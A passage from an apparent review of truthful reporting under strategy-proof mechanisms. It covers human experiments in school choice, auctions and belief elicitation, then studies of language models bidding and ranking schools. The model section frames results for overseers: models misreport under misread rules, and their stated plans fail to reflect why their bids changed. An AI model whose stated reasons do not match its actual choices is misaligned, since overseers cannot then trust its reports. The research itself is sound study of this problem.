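Low ability and low expectations usually occur together, so it is hard to tell from admissions data which of them matters. Hassidim and colleagues separated them using data from one of Li's experiments. Subjects in groups of four each privately learned a random priority score from 1 to 10, then ranked four cash prizes worth up to \$1.25 each. The subject with the highest score got first pick. Since everyone wants more money, the honest list ranks the prizes by value, but 29 percent of the 720 lists were false. On the fitted line, the share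 of false lists falls from about 45 percent at a score of 1 to about 11 percent at a score of 10.

The scores were random, so ability can't explain this difference. People misreported more because they expected to do badly. But all the main explanations predict this. If a subject has a score of 1, the other three all have higher scores 73 percent of the time, and then she picks last and her list makes no difference. She also has little chance of a good prize, and a loss-averse person would rather not hope for one. And if she believes she can game the system, she has the most reason to try.

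Overall, though, subjects who submitted a false list lost an average of 21 cents, in a game where the average profit was 64 cents a round. Subjects with a score of 10 usually picked first, so those who put a smaller prize at the top of their list usually won less than they could have.

The evidence on ability is less consistent. In the same experiment, women with higher college grades misreported more, but there was no such relationship among men. Freer and colleagues also found that parents who did better on reasoning puzzles were less truthful. Applicants' expectations about the competition seem to predict misreporting more reliably than their reasoning ability does.

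Those expectations should not matter in a strategy-proof mechanism, but they did in a laboratory experiment by Meisner, Süer and colleagues, described in *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*. Participants applied to hypothetical schools that admitted applicants in order of rank. Participants submitted different lists when they had biased beliefs about their own rank, and changed their lists again when the experimenters gave them more information.

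### Who loses by it

Supporters of strategy-proof school choice argue that it protects families who lack the time or knowledge to strategise. If weaker applicants misreport most, some of the people the rules are meant to protect will still lose out. In Israel, the misreports that researchers could detect did little direct harm, and the three applicants who clearly lost a scholarship still got into the same program.

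False lists could do more damage in Mexico City, where a match fills more than 238,000 public high-school seats a year. An exam determines the order in which students choose, but they must submit their lists before they take it. Bobba and Frisancho gave a mock exam to students from poorer neighbourhoods and told some of them their scores. Among students who had underestimated themselves, those who learned their scores gave academic programs an 18 percent larger share of their lists than those who didn't.

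Bobba and Frisancho think these students learned that they were more able than they had realised and came to want a more academic education. Hassidim and colleagues think it more likely that the students had wanted one all along and now saw that they could get in. The data don't show which explanation is right, though a single mock exam probably changes a student's view of her exam prospects more than her view of her ability. If Hassidim and colleagues are right, capable students from poor neighbourhoods had been giving up places at academic schools because they wrongly thought it was pointless to ask for them.

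Loss aversion would have a similar effect on who gets in. In the model of *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, some students hide their preference for elite schools to protect themselves from disappointment. Weaker students who are more confident, or who mind disappointment less, rank the schools honestly and take the places, so admission depends partly on temperament. It is less clear that anyone should intervene here, because a student who avoids an elite school for this reason may have chosen what suits her.

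### Reading preferences from false lists

Researchers often use lists from strategy-proof mechanisms to estimate what people want, assuming the lists are honest. Suppose every Israeli applicant would like a scholarship, but 37 percent of weaker applicants and 16 percent of stronger ones submit lists that hide this. An analyst who trusts the lists will conclude that 63 percent of the weaker group and 84 percent of the stronger group want the money. She may then advise universities that scholarships are a poor way to attract weaker applicants, even though both groups want them equally. More data won't correct this error, because the false lists mostly understate what people want, so their errors don't cancel out.

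Studies that compare deferred acceptance with older, manipulable mechanisms can have a similar flaw. They commonly divide applicants into sophisticated people, who strategise only when it helps them, and naive people, who always tell the truth. Both types would rank honestly under deferred acceptance. The Israeli lists suggest that a third type misreports under either mechanism. A study that leaves this type out will tend to overstate how much a school district would increase honest ranking by switching to deferred acceptance.

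## Do simpler rules and better explanations restore truthful reports?

If people misreport mainly because they misunderstand the rules, making the rules easier to follow should produce more honest reports. Economists have tried changing the format of a mechanism, rewriting its description, telling participants that honesty pays, and showing them exactly what each report would earn. The first two helped to varying degrees, but the last made people less truthful.

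### Clock auctions and taking turns

Li tested his theory of obvious strategy-proofness with 144 students at Ohio State University. The theory favours rules that spare people case-by-case reasoning. Groups of four bid for a money prize that was worth a different amount to each of them, up to \$130. Half the groups played ten sealed second-price auctions, and the other half played ten ascending clock auctions. The instructions for the two formats were about equally long and easy to read. Li left out any advice on the best strategy, because subjects might have followed a hint just to please the experimenter.

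Li compared the second-highest bid in each auction, which sets the price, with what it would have been if everyone had bid honestly. The groups then played ten auctions with an unfamiliar rule. A random amount of up to \$3, unknown in advance, was added to the price, and the highest bidder won only if she had been willing to pay the higher price. Finally, the students competed for cash prizes, with their order of priority set at random. Some groups submitted the ranked lists that Hassidim and colleagues later analysed, and others took turns picking from the prizes that were left.

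| Game | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction, average error | 1–5 | \$8.04 | \$3.19 |
| | 6–10 | \$4.99 | \$1.77 |
| Auction with the twist, average error | 1–5 | \$3.99 | \$1.83 |
| | 6–10 | \$3.69 | \$1.29 |
| Prize game, share with a wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43% | 8% |
| | 6–10 | 29% | 7% |

These are large effects. If everyone had bid honestly, the winner of a standard auction would have made about \$4, so the average error in the sealed auctions was larger than that profit. In 2017, Li repeated the prize game with 404 other students, who played it only once for prizes twelve times as large. The outcome was wrong in 40 percent of the games with lists and 8 percent of the games with turns. A false list counted as an error only if it changed who got which prize, so careless lists from people who picked last don't explain the gap.

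### What the clock contributes

In a clock auction, unlike a sealed one, bidders watch the price rise, decide as it rises, and see their rivals drop out. Of these differences, only deciding as the price rises makes honest bidding obviously dominant, so Li's comparison doesn't show whether obviousness caused the improvement. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch summarise an experiment that separates these features.

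They added three formats to Li's two. In the first, students submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock auction in which the computer dropped them out at the price they had bid, so it differed from an ordinary sealed auction only in how the result was announced. The second was the same but hid how many bidders remained. The third was a live clock auction that also hid this number. Between 64 and 72 students in Berlin played each of the five formats, using Li's random draws and translations of his instructions.

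Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's results for the two original formats matched Li's almost exactly. After the first three rounds, about half of the clock's advantage came from merely watching a clock after bidding. Live bidding added another 12 percent, which could easily be chance. Almost 40 percent came from seeing rivals drop out during live bidding. This effect is puzzling, because a bidder who knows what the prize is worth to her has no use for the information. They know of no theory that predicts it, but they found that bidders in the ordinary clock auction made smaller errors if a rival in the previous round had bid close to their own value.

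In every format, most students began by bidding too low. In the ordinary sealed auction, many later bid too high, until about 40 percent of bids exceeded the bidder's value by more than €1. This share stayed below 20 percent in the other formats. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch fitted a model to the bids in which a bidder in the ordinary sealed auction compares all possible bids at once, while a bidder who has watched the clock considers whether to go one step higher. In the model, the gain from another step disappears as the price approaches her value, so she is less likely to bid above it.

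Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch conclude that people don't look for a dominant strategy, even an obvious one, and have to discover it through feedback. This is a serious problem for Li's explanation of the clock auction, but it leaves some of his case intact. In the first round, average errors were €6–10 with live bidding and €12–15 without it, and only the first round matters to a family choosing schools once. But live bidding may have had this advantage because it was more familiar. With the unfamiliar twist, it had no advantage even in the first round, although everyone had played ten ordinary auctions by then.

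Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch also left out the prize game, where Li's subjects did much better when they took turns, even if they played only once. A person who picks from the prizes in front of her doesn't have to imagine which ones might be gone. But an obviously strategy-proof version of uniform rationing, a rule for dividing a fixed quantity among people who each want a particular amount, didn't improve performance in an experiment.

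### Describing the menu

Some mechanisms have no obviously strategy-proof version, and a school district may not want to run a live procedure. The district can still change how it explains the rules, for example by using the menu description that Gonczarowski and colleagues proposed. In this description, an applicant's list can't change her menu of schools and is only used to pick her favourite from it.

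The same idea applies to the second-price auction. If the highest rival bid is 27, a bidder's menu has two items: getting the prize for 27, or getting nothing and paying nothing. She gets the prize if she bids more than 27 and nothing if she bids less. If the prize is worth 30 to her, she should want it at that price, and bidding 30 gets it. She doesn't need to know the rival bid in advance, because bidding her true value gets her the better item from every such menu.

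Katuščák and Kittsteiner tested a similar description of top trading cycles in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler* (2024). Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each have a work shift they could swap. In the usual description, each person points to the owner of the shift they want most, anyone in a closed loop trades and leaves, and the rest point again. Cal likes his own shift best, so he points to himself and leaves with it. Ben wanted Cal's shift first and Ana's second, so he now points to Ana. She can trade with him or keep her own shift, so her menu is Ben's shift and her own.

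Ana would like Cal's shift best and Ben's second. The usual description might make her worry that pointing to Cal first would waste her chance with Ben. The menu shows that Cal's shift was never available and that asking for it doesn't remove Ben's. In the experiment, where applicants competed for positions, Katuščák and Kittsteiner's description increased truthful reporting. The increase was larger among people with better number skills, so the people who most need an explanation may benefit least from this one.

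Gonczarowski, Heffetz and two co-authors (2024) measured understanding and behaviour separately. They gave each of 542 participants one of five descriptions of deferred acceptance or its strategy-proofness, then tested their understanding. Many learned to work out who would be matched with whom with the help of an interactive display, but this didn't mean they understood why no false list could help them. The same gap in understanding may explain why most of the Colchester parents passed a quiz on the rules but submitted false lists.

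A menu description of strategy-proofness taught participants the property significantly better than the other descriptions did, but the average effect on behaviour was small. Participants whose understanding passed a certain threshold played the honest strategy at very high rates, but the average effect can still be small if the better description brings few additional people past that threshold. For example, if it brings an extra 10 percent of people past it, and their rate of honest play rises from 50 to 90 percent, the overall rate rises by only 4 points.

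People who score well on such a test may differ from the others in ways that would have made them honest anyway. General reasoning ability doesn't seem to be one of those differences, since the Colchester parents who were better at puzzles were less truthful. It is therefore plausible that understanding the property itself matters. But only the descriptions were randomly assigned, so their average effect is the safer guide to what a designer can expect.

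Li's prize game also suggests that a transparent description is not enough to elicit truthful reports. The game uses serial dictatorship, which Gonczarowski and colleagues give as their example of a mechanism whose ordinary description already makes strategy-proofness evident. Yet many of Li's subjects submitted false lists, and in the single-round version those who did lost \$2.30 on average. The most common mistake was to swap the two best prizes.

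### Showing people what honesty pays

Danz and colleagues tested the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances to win a fixed prize, by asking subjects to report a probability they had already been told. A computer picked one of two urns, and subjects saw the chance that it had picked the red one, for example eight in ten.

In their version, the rule compares the report $q$ with two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the urn is red, the subject wins \$8 when at least one of the numbers is below $q$, which happens with probability $1-(1-q)^2$. If it is blue, she wins when at least one is above $q$, which happens with probability $1-q^2$. If the true chance of red is $p$, her overall chance of winning is

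$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-q^2\right] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

Her chance is highest when $q = p$, and the squared term is the price of misreporting. When the chance of red is 0.8, her options include these:

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
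| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Danz and colleagues told their subjects that the most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw how the payment worked, with the two chances of winning updating on the screen as they moved a slider. A second group had the same information and a calculator for the overall chance of winning. A third group saw no numbers except the \$8 prize. Each group had about 60 students, who answered the question in ten rounds with different urns and odds.

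| What subjects saw | False reports, all odds | False reports, uneven odds | Of these, moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3 points |
| Payment details and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9 points |
| No payment details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8 points |

The students who saw the payment details gave nearly twice as many false reports as those who didn't. The average false report missed the stated chance by about 17 percentage points, which is too much to be a rounding error. Only 15 percent of the students who saw the details were truthful in every round, compared with half of those who didn't.

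A fourth group started without payment details but learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. In the first two rounds, 21.7 percent of their reports were false, as in the group that saw no details. In the last two rounds, 34.2 percent were false. People became less truthful as they learned more about the rule, whereas in some auctions feedback corrects mistakes.

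The lottery table suggests why. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 raises the chance of winning by 15 points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 points if it is red. This looks like an improvement to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely, but it lowers the overall chance by one point. The temptation is stronger when someone is nearly certain. Reporting 0.89 instead of 0.99 raises her chance of winning from 2 to 21 percent if the urn is blue and lowers it by only about one point if it is red. Because the misreport barely lowers her overall chance of winning, she also has little reason to think harder.

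Some subjects chose false reports deliberately. One explained afterwards that a report of 50 percent gave him a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked. He may have misjudged his overall chance or preferred a gamble that didn't depend on the urn. The calculator should correct only the misjudgment. With it, reports no longer tended towards 50 percent, but many were still false. Danz and colleagues estimate that 38 percent of the false reports at uneven odds would have occurred even without payment details, 25 percent came from failing to combine the two chances, and 37 percent came from something else about the incentives. These shares are rough because they come from comparing different people. Like the menu description, the calculator mainly helped people who were already better at careful reasoning.

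The students' ordinary attitudes to risk didn't predict their false reports. But when Danz and colleagues offered another group the same pairs of chances as plain gambles, with no mention of beliefs, most still didn't choose the pair that gave them the best overall chance. Their choices again moved towards the middle, so the incentives themselves cause at least part of the problem.

False reports of this kind can change what researchers conclude. Danz and colleagues reran a well-known study that found men are more confident than women about their performance, and that this helps explain why men enter more competitions. They got the same results when they withheld the payment details from participants, but when they provided the details, the difference in reported confidence disappeared and confidence no longer helped explain who competed.

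In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards 50 percent. Because they used the same data, they could check the analysis but not whether other people would behave the same way. In the experiments in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, however, the binarized scoring rule brought reports closer to the true probability than the older quadratic rule did. Danz and colleagues accept this, and they cite earlier work in which people reported better under incentive-compatible payments than under other payments, and worst with no payment. They object to showing people the rule's details and to assuming that a better rule is good enough.

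### Being told to be honest

The group without payment details shows how well advice can work by itself. These students knew that they could win \$8 and that accuracy gave them the best chance, but not why. Only one of the 60 accepted an offer to see the exact payment rule afterwards. They were the most truthful group, though only 70 percent said they understood how their answers affected their pay, compared with 83 percent of those who saw the details. The stated odds are also the easiest answer to give, so some of these students might have been honest without the advice.

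The group with payment details received the same advice, but many of them followed the numbers, which seemed to contradict it. In this experiment, advice worked best when people had no payment details to check it against, which is a problem for anyone who wants reporters to understand the incentive.

Outside the laboratory, people can usually check advice against rumours, other parents' stories or experience with an older system. Correct advice failed with many parents in Denver and New Orleans, who had their own theories of how the match worked, and with some of the Israeli psychology applicants. Repeating the advice more often may not persuade such people, because they already have a theory that explains why an official would give it.

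### When the operator could mislead

The students without payment details couldn't see the rule, so their reports couldn't depend on it. If Danz and colleagues had secretly paid the most for a report of 50 percent, these students would have answered the same way. Their honesty came from the promise, their own habits or the ease of the task. An honest, competent operator can use this kind of obedience to get accurate reports, but the danger is that a false promise would work just as well.

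Such a promise can hurt people, as when Google falsely claimed that honest bidding was best in its early advertising auctions. According to Li, the company also said that Nobel Prize-winning theory would spare advertisers "that feeling you've paid too much". In these auctions, the highest bidder got the best position on the page, the second-highest got the second position, and so on, and each paid the next-highest bid for each click.

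Suppose the top position brings 100 clicks and the second brings 80. An advertiser values a click at \$10, and her rivals bid \$8 and \$2. If she bids \$10, she gets the top position, pays \$8 a click and makes \$200. If she bids \$5, she gets the second position, pays \$2 a click and makes \$640. An advertiser who trusted Google and bid her true value would have made \$440 less. She could have seen this in a table of payoffs. A table also led Danz's subjects away from honesty, but under a rule that did reward it. People respond as well as they can to the payoffs they see, so a designer who shows them payoffs helps them catch false claims about the rule but also has to accept that they will sometimes make mistakes.

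A clock auction requires bidders to trust promises less, because a bidder only has to compare the current price with her value. Even if a rival is fake, she has no reason to quit before the price reaches her value.

*Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) examines when an auctioneer has a reason to follow the rules even if no single bidder could catch him breaking them. In a sealed second-price auction, he can gain by lying. If the two highest bids are 50 and 36, he can tell the winner that the other bid was 49 and collect 13 more. He can't do this in a first-price auction, because the winner pays her own bid, but bidding her true value is then no longer her best strategy.

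In a clock auction, the auctioneer can invent a rival to push up the price, but the real bidder may quit. Suppose bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 60 and the auctioneer starts at 30, the best minimum price for him. By 36, only one bidder remains. He can sell to her now for 36 or try for 42 with a fake rival. Her value is equally likely to be anywhere from 36 to 60, so there is a three-quarters chance that she stays in at 42. Pushing the price to 42 would therefore earn him 31.5 on average, so he does better by selling at 36. Akbarpour and Li prove that, among revenue-maximising auctions in which only winners pay and bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution, the ascending auction is the only one that is both strategy-proof and credible in this sense.

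A menu description protects people less than this. A reader who follows the argument knows that honesty is best under the rules as described, so she would notice if an official drew the wrong conclusion from them. But she can't tell whether the software follows those rules. A district could give Ana the menu description and then run a procedure in which early acceptances are final. Her safe list might have served her better under that procedure. To check her menu, she would need the other applicants' lists, which the district has good reason to keep private.

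## Do language models respond correctly to stated incentives?

Researchers have been rerunning classic economics experiments with language models in place of student participants. The models receive the rules as text, then bid in an auction or rank schools. The rules have a known best strategy, so researchers can measure how far each answer falls short of it.

The models earn nothing, though. Their only incentive is a sentence in the prompt, the model's input text. For example, in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) told each bidder that its top priority was "to place a bid that maximizes your expected profit". Experiments like this show whether a model can work out what a rule rewards and act on it, but they are poor evidence of what the model would learn if a developer trained it under the same rule.

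### Bidding below value

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran second-price auctions with four models from 2024 and early 2025. Each auction had three bidders, who each privately learned their own value for the item, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. In the sealed version, a model wrote a short plan and then a bid. In the clock version, the price rose in steps of 50 cents, and the model chose at each step whether to stay in, without ever learning when its rivals had left. The table shows the average gap between bid and value.

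| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −\$0.50 | −\$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −\$1.60 | −\$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −\$3.30 | −\$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −\$5.30 | −\$0.30 |

All four models bid too low on average in the sealed auctions, and all four bid closer to their true values in the clock auctions. Even the largest average underbid costs the bidder little. If her rivals bid their true values, a bidder who values the item at \$30 and bids \$5.30 too low gives up about 31 cents of an expected profit of \$3.75. Claude's average understates its errors because its high and low bids partly cancel out. Its typical sealed bid was about \$2 away from its true value.

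In Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch's experiment, a large part of the clock's advantage for people came from seeing rivals drop out. The models never saw rivals drop out, so that can't explain the improvement here. But the clock also replaces an open-ended number with a yes-or-no choice and puts the current price next to the bidder's value at every step, and Zhu and colleagues don't claim to know which of these changes helps. The clock records less than a sealed bid, since the auction stops when the second-to-last bidder leaves and nobody learns how far the winner would have gone. Among losing bidders, the average exit was within \$0.33 to \$1.16 of the bidder's value, depending on the model.

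People tend to overbid in second-price auctions, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini mostly err by underbidding. In a 1993 experiment that Shah and colleagues use as a benchmark, 67 percent of human bids were above the bidder's value and only 6 percent were below it. Of the models' bids that were clearly off, 81 percent of GPT-4o's and all of Gemini's were too low, while about two thirds of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were too high. The errors differed less in size than in direction. As a share of the average honest bid, the average error was 3.0 percent for Gemini, 8.7 percent for GPT-4o and 9.7 percent for Claude, compared with a rough estimate of 5.6 percent for people. These models are therefore not simply imitating human bidders, despite being trained on human writing.

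Practice didn't help either. When Shah and colleagues repeated sealed auctions and showed the bidders earlier results, they found no meaningful learning.

### A plan for a different auction

Zhu and colleagues kept the plan that came with each of almost 22,000 bids. The most common plan in the sealed second-price auction would have suited a first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid. For example, GPT-4o, with a value of \$34, wrote "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win" and bid \$33.90.

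Results from auctions with other payment rules suggest that GPT-4o bid below its value out of habit. In a third-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. With three bidders in equilibrium, the correct bid is two thirds of one's value in a first-price auction, the full value in a second-price auction, and twice the value in a third-price auction. Although the correct bid triples across these rules, GPT-4o's bids averaged 82, 88 and 88 percent of its value, respectively. It stated a plan to bid below its value in 66, 68 and 60 percent of cases.

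In the basic version of the task, none of GPT-4o's 150 plans described the second-price auction as first-price. If GPT-4o had misread the rule, it would probably have described it wrongly at least sometimes, so it seems more likely to be bidding from habit. Claude called the auction first-price in about 19 percent of its plans, so some of its errors may be real misreadings.

Some plans appear to contain a false belief about the incentive. One Gemini plan, for a value of \$44, was to bid \$43.90 to avoid risking a loss. Under the second-price rule, bidding \$44 could not have caused a loss, so a model that believes it could has misperceived its incentive by the definition used here. The mistake costs almost nothing, though, because it matters only if the highest rival bid falls between \$43.90 and \$44.

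Most of the damage came from plans that didn't relate the bid to the bidder's value at all. Under these plans the average bid was \$4.84 too low, compared with \$1.84 when a plan proposed bidding a little below value. Gemma wrote more than half of the plans that didn't relate the bid to value, and about five in six of Gemma's expressed a worry about paying too much. A bidder here can overpay only by bidding above its value, although fear of overpaying is sensible in many markets.

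### Descriptions that helped and prompts that hurt

Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed auction and changed only the accompanying text. One addition, the payoff tree, explains that a bidder with the highest bid wins and pays the second-highest bid, while any other bidder loses and pays nothing. It adds that a bidder's own bid determines whether they win, but not how much they pay if they win. A shorter addition, the safety statement, makes only this last point.

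They also tested deferred acceptance with four students and four schools. The prompt gave each model its own preferences in order, so a model could answer truthfully by copying them. It also listed the schools by popularity, which should not have affected the answer. Still, the models put 4.2 percent of school pairs in the wrong order. A list of four schools contains six pairs, so this is about one misordered pair in every four lists.

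For school lists, the payoff tree shows how a rejected student moves on to her next choice, and the safety statement is "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate." Other prompts included instructions for the models to think about their rivals or to plan ahead.

| Added text | Average error in bids | School pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| None | \$3.20 | 4.2% |
| Payoff tree | \$1.29 | 1.7% |
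| Safety statement | \$1.95 | 0.2% |
| Consider what the others will do | \$3.93 | 5.1% |
| Consider what the others think you will do | \$3.87 | 9.1% |
| Plan for one rejection | not tested | 7.8% |
| Plan for two rejections | not tested | 5.1% |
| Act as a risk-averse person | \$4.71 | 18.8% |

The safety statement almost eliminated errors in the school lists, leaving about one swapped pair in eighty lists. This effect is much larger than descriptions of deferred acceptance usually have on people. But the models may have accepted the designer's statement without checking it against the rules, in which case a false statement would work equally well. Zhu and colleagues have run pilot tests with a false safety statement on stronger models but have not released the results. Those results would be more informative for an overseer than more evidence that the true statement helps.

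The payoff tree for school lists is better evidence that models can use an explanation. It shows what happens after each rejection without stating that rejection is harmless, and errors still fell by more than half across the four models combined.

Planning for a rejection made the lists worse, which is odd because the planning prompt has nearly the same content as the payoff tree. The payoff tree shows where a rejected student applies next, whereas under the planning prompt the model has to work this out and then consider whether it should affect the ranking. Gemma's error rate rose from 2.6 to 12.7 percent and GPT-4o's from 1.0 to 4.8 percent, but Claude's and Gemini's barely changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prompt leads the weaker models to think strategically about a procedure they can't fully analyse.

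A simpler explanation is that the question is leading, since a reader who is asked whether something should change her answer may assume that it should. The prompt about what rivals will do ends with a similar question, and it also made play worse. Another prompt, which said that all bidders were rational and hinted that they would all settle on the same strategy, reduced the average error from \$3.16 to \$2.13, although this improvement is statistically fragile. If models follow such hints, a designer can't assume that a question that sounds neutral won't influence their answers.

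The advice to consider the worst case had almost no overall effect on bids, because it can correct only bids that are too high and these models mostly bid too low. A bidder who values the item at 30 can lose money only by bidding more than 30. Every bid from 0 to 30 has the same worst outcome, a profit of zero. So a model that reasons perfectly about worst cases will reject a bid of 36 but has no reason to prefer 30 to 24.

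Misreporting under the risk-averse persona is harder to justify, because caution gives no reason to misreport under either mechanism. The models apparently copied behavior that would be cautious in other settings.

Breaking the school choice into steps gave a less clear result than the auction clock. Zhu and colleagues used school priorities for which deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version, and asked students one at a time whether a particular school was their favourite among those left. Gemini and GPT-4o made no mistakes in 179 and 188 decisions, and Gemma made 3 in 210. Claude made 16 in 194, 13 of which were refusals of its favourite school. The prompt said that a school would remain available after a refusal, which was not always true, so refusing could have looked harmless to a model that took the prompt literally. These error rates are per answer, so they can't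 be compared directly with error rates for complete lists.

### Better bids without better reasons

If a description improves a model's bids by helping it understand the auction, we might expect the model's plans to mention what it understood. Zhu and colleagues searched the plans for phrases showing that the model understood the incentive, and compared changes in the use of these phrases with changes in the bids.

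The safety statement reduced the average error by \$1.25, but none of the 600 plans repeated the point that a bid doesn't set the price. The share that correctly stated the payment rule did not meaningfully change, going from 3.9 to 2.8 percent. The payoff tree reduced errors even more, but the share of plans mentioning the second price stayed at 33 percent. With the worst-case advice, the share of plans mentioning worst cases rose from 2 to 43 percent, while the bids stayed about the same. None of the four prompts that Zhu and colleagues chose as their main tests improved both the bids and the stated reasons.

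The plans still predicted the bids well, since the model nearly always bid very close to any dollar amount a plan named. But the plans did not show why a better description had led to a better bid.

This gap is uncertain, partly because the prompt limited plans to 50 words, and a bidder can understand an argument without repeating it in a short note. The keyword search also misses unusual phrasing. When Zhu and colleagues had another language model classify a sample of the plans, it agreed only moderately with the keyword search, but it also found that few plans (2.7 percent) explained why honest bidding is safe.

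The improvement in bids is also less certain than the averages suggest. The effects of both helpful descriptions are statistically significant when tested individually, but narrowly miss significance after a correction for all twenty prompts tested. They also fail a stricter test that treats each model as one data point, though almost no effect could pass that test with only four models.

Even so, this result contrasts with Gonczarowski and colleagues' experiment, in which a menu description taught people why honesty was safe but changed their behaviour little on average. Here, descriptions changed behaviour with no visible change in understanding. An overseer who takes a good explanation of a protocol as a sign that the incentive will work could therefore be wrong about both people and models.

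The clock auctions suggest that models don't need to state the right rule to follow it. Claude's average error was 27 cents when its plan included staying in while the price was below its value, and 43 cents when it didn't. Both are far smaller than its errors with sealed bids.

### Stronger models

Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that make mistakes, but they also ran the auctions with four stronger models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). With the ordinary rules, the stronger models' bids missed their values by an average of 3 cents. Neither the payoff tree nor the safety statement improved on that.

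The newer models also gave formal arguments for honest bidding more often. GPT-5 did so in 55 percent of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 in 43 percent, GPT-5 mini in 36 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12 percent, while no older model did so in more than 1.2 percent. The gap between reasons and choices therefore applies to the older models, because a model that already gives the right argument and the right bid has no room to improve one without the other.

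Some of the stronger models still bid less honestly when the auction was described differently. One prompt used a menu description, in the spirit of Gonczarowski and colleagues, which said that the highest rival bid would set a "price to win" and that a bidder who exceeded this price would win and pay it. This restates the second-price rule, and it made no clear difference to the older models. But Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to \$8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 12 cents to \$2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid honestly.

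In 145 of its plans, mostly written in response to this description, Claude Sonnet 5 worked out the equilibrium of a first-price auction and concluded that it should bid two thirds of its value. With values averaging \$24.50, that means bidding about \$8.20 below value, close to the error observed. This is the clearest case of a misperceived incentive in these experiments. A description meant to make honesty look safe led the model to optimise correctly for the wrong rule, so it misreported under the real one. The forecaster who thought her penalty was the absolute error made the same kind of mistake.

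Stronger models already report almost truthfully in a standard auction, so better descriptions can barely improve their reports. But a description that they misread can still cause large misreports.

One reason may be that the second-price auction is among the most familiar examples in economics. A model that recognises it can recall that honest bidding is best without working that out. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with unfamiliar wording, though the experiment doesn't establish that the model relied on recognition. The possibility matters for oversight because a new protocol won't be in any textbook. Zhu and colleagues' results for stronger models also cover only auctions, so it is unclear how these models would rank schools.

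The later version of Shah and colleagues' paper includes some evidence that GPT-5 mini did more than recall a single answer. It bid almost exactly two thirds of its value in first-price auctions and almost exactly its full value in second-price auctions, so unlike GPT-4o, it responded to the payment rule. Both auctions are textbook cases, so it may have recalled both bids, but it still had to tell the two rules apart.

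GPT-5 mini did worse when the item was worth the same to everybody and each bidder had only a noisy estimate of that worth. The winner in such an auction is usually the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, so a good bidder bids less to compensate. Its average error was about 30 percent of the theoretical bid in the first-price version and 15 percent in the second-price version, each based on 30 bids. These auctions have no strategy that is best whatever the others do, which makes them closer to debate than the private-value auctions in which the model did so well.

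GPT-5 mini also failed to finish any of the clock auctions. It stated the right strategy at the start but didn't go through the procedure step by step, so there were no bids to record. An overseer may get no usable report even from a model that understands the incentive.

In a smaller study, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 second-price auctions with each of two Llama models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly its value of 90 every time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B bid its exact value once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The item still went to the bidder who valued it most in all 60 auctions. If the rivals valued it at 65 and 40, as in the paper's example, every bid in that range would have won at the same price.

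Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the incentive guarantee worked for one model and failed for the other. That describes the reports fairly, but the failure occurred in a case where honesty earned nothing extra. Repeating nearly the same question thirty times also measures a model's consistency more than its ability to handle different values. In the first run, Llama 4 Scout looked less honest than it was because the software reading its answers extracted the wrong number.

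### Honest lists under rules that reward lying

Models seem to rank options more honestly than people do in matching markets. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had models act for people finding jobs, choosing high schools and getting nursery places. The models reported truthfully at substantially higher rates than human subjects in comparable experiments, under both ordinary deferred acceptance and the efficiency-adjusted version.

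The results from Zhu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They found an average of one swapped pair of schools for every four lists. Every false list has at least one swapped pair, so at least about three quarters of the lists were completely truthful. In Guillen and Veszteg's experiment, which also had four schools, 68 percent of the students were truthful under the same mechanism. The comparison is rough because the students had a different market and real money at stake, and many other groups of people have been truthful far less often.

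But Hoshino and colleagues found that top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof (honesty is the best strategy), didn't always produce more truthful reports than the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, which isn't. Cerrone and colleagues saw something similar in people.

This could mean that models rank honestly by default. They receive a list of preferences and have to submit one, so copying is the obvious thing to do. It could also mean that they looked for a profitable lie under the adjusted mechanism and didn't find one. The difference matters for a more capable model, which might keep copying but would be better at finding lies. Either way, high rates of honesty in these markets are weak evidence that models respond to the incentive.

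GPT-4o's bids also support this caution. The model shaded its bids by about the same amount whether shading was right or wrong, so an experimenter who tested it only in first-price auctions would have thought it fairly competent.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

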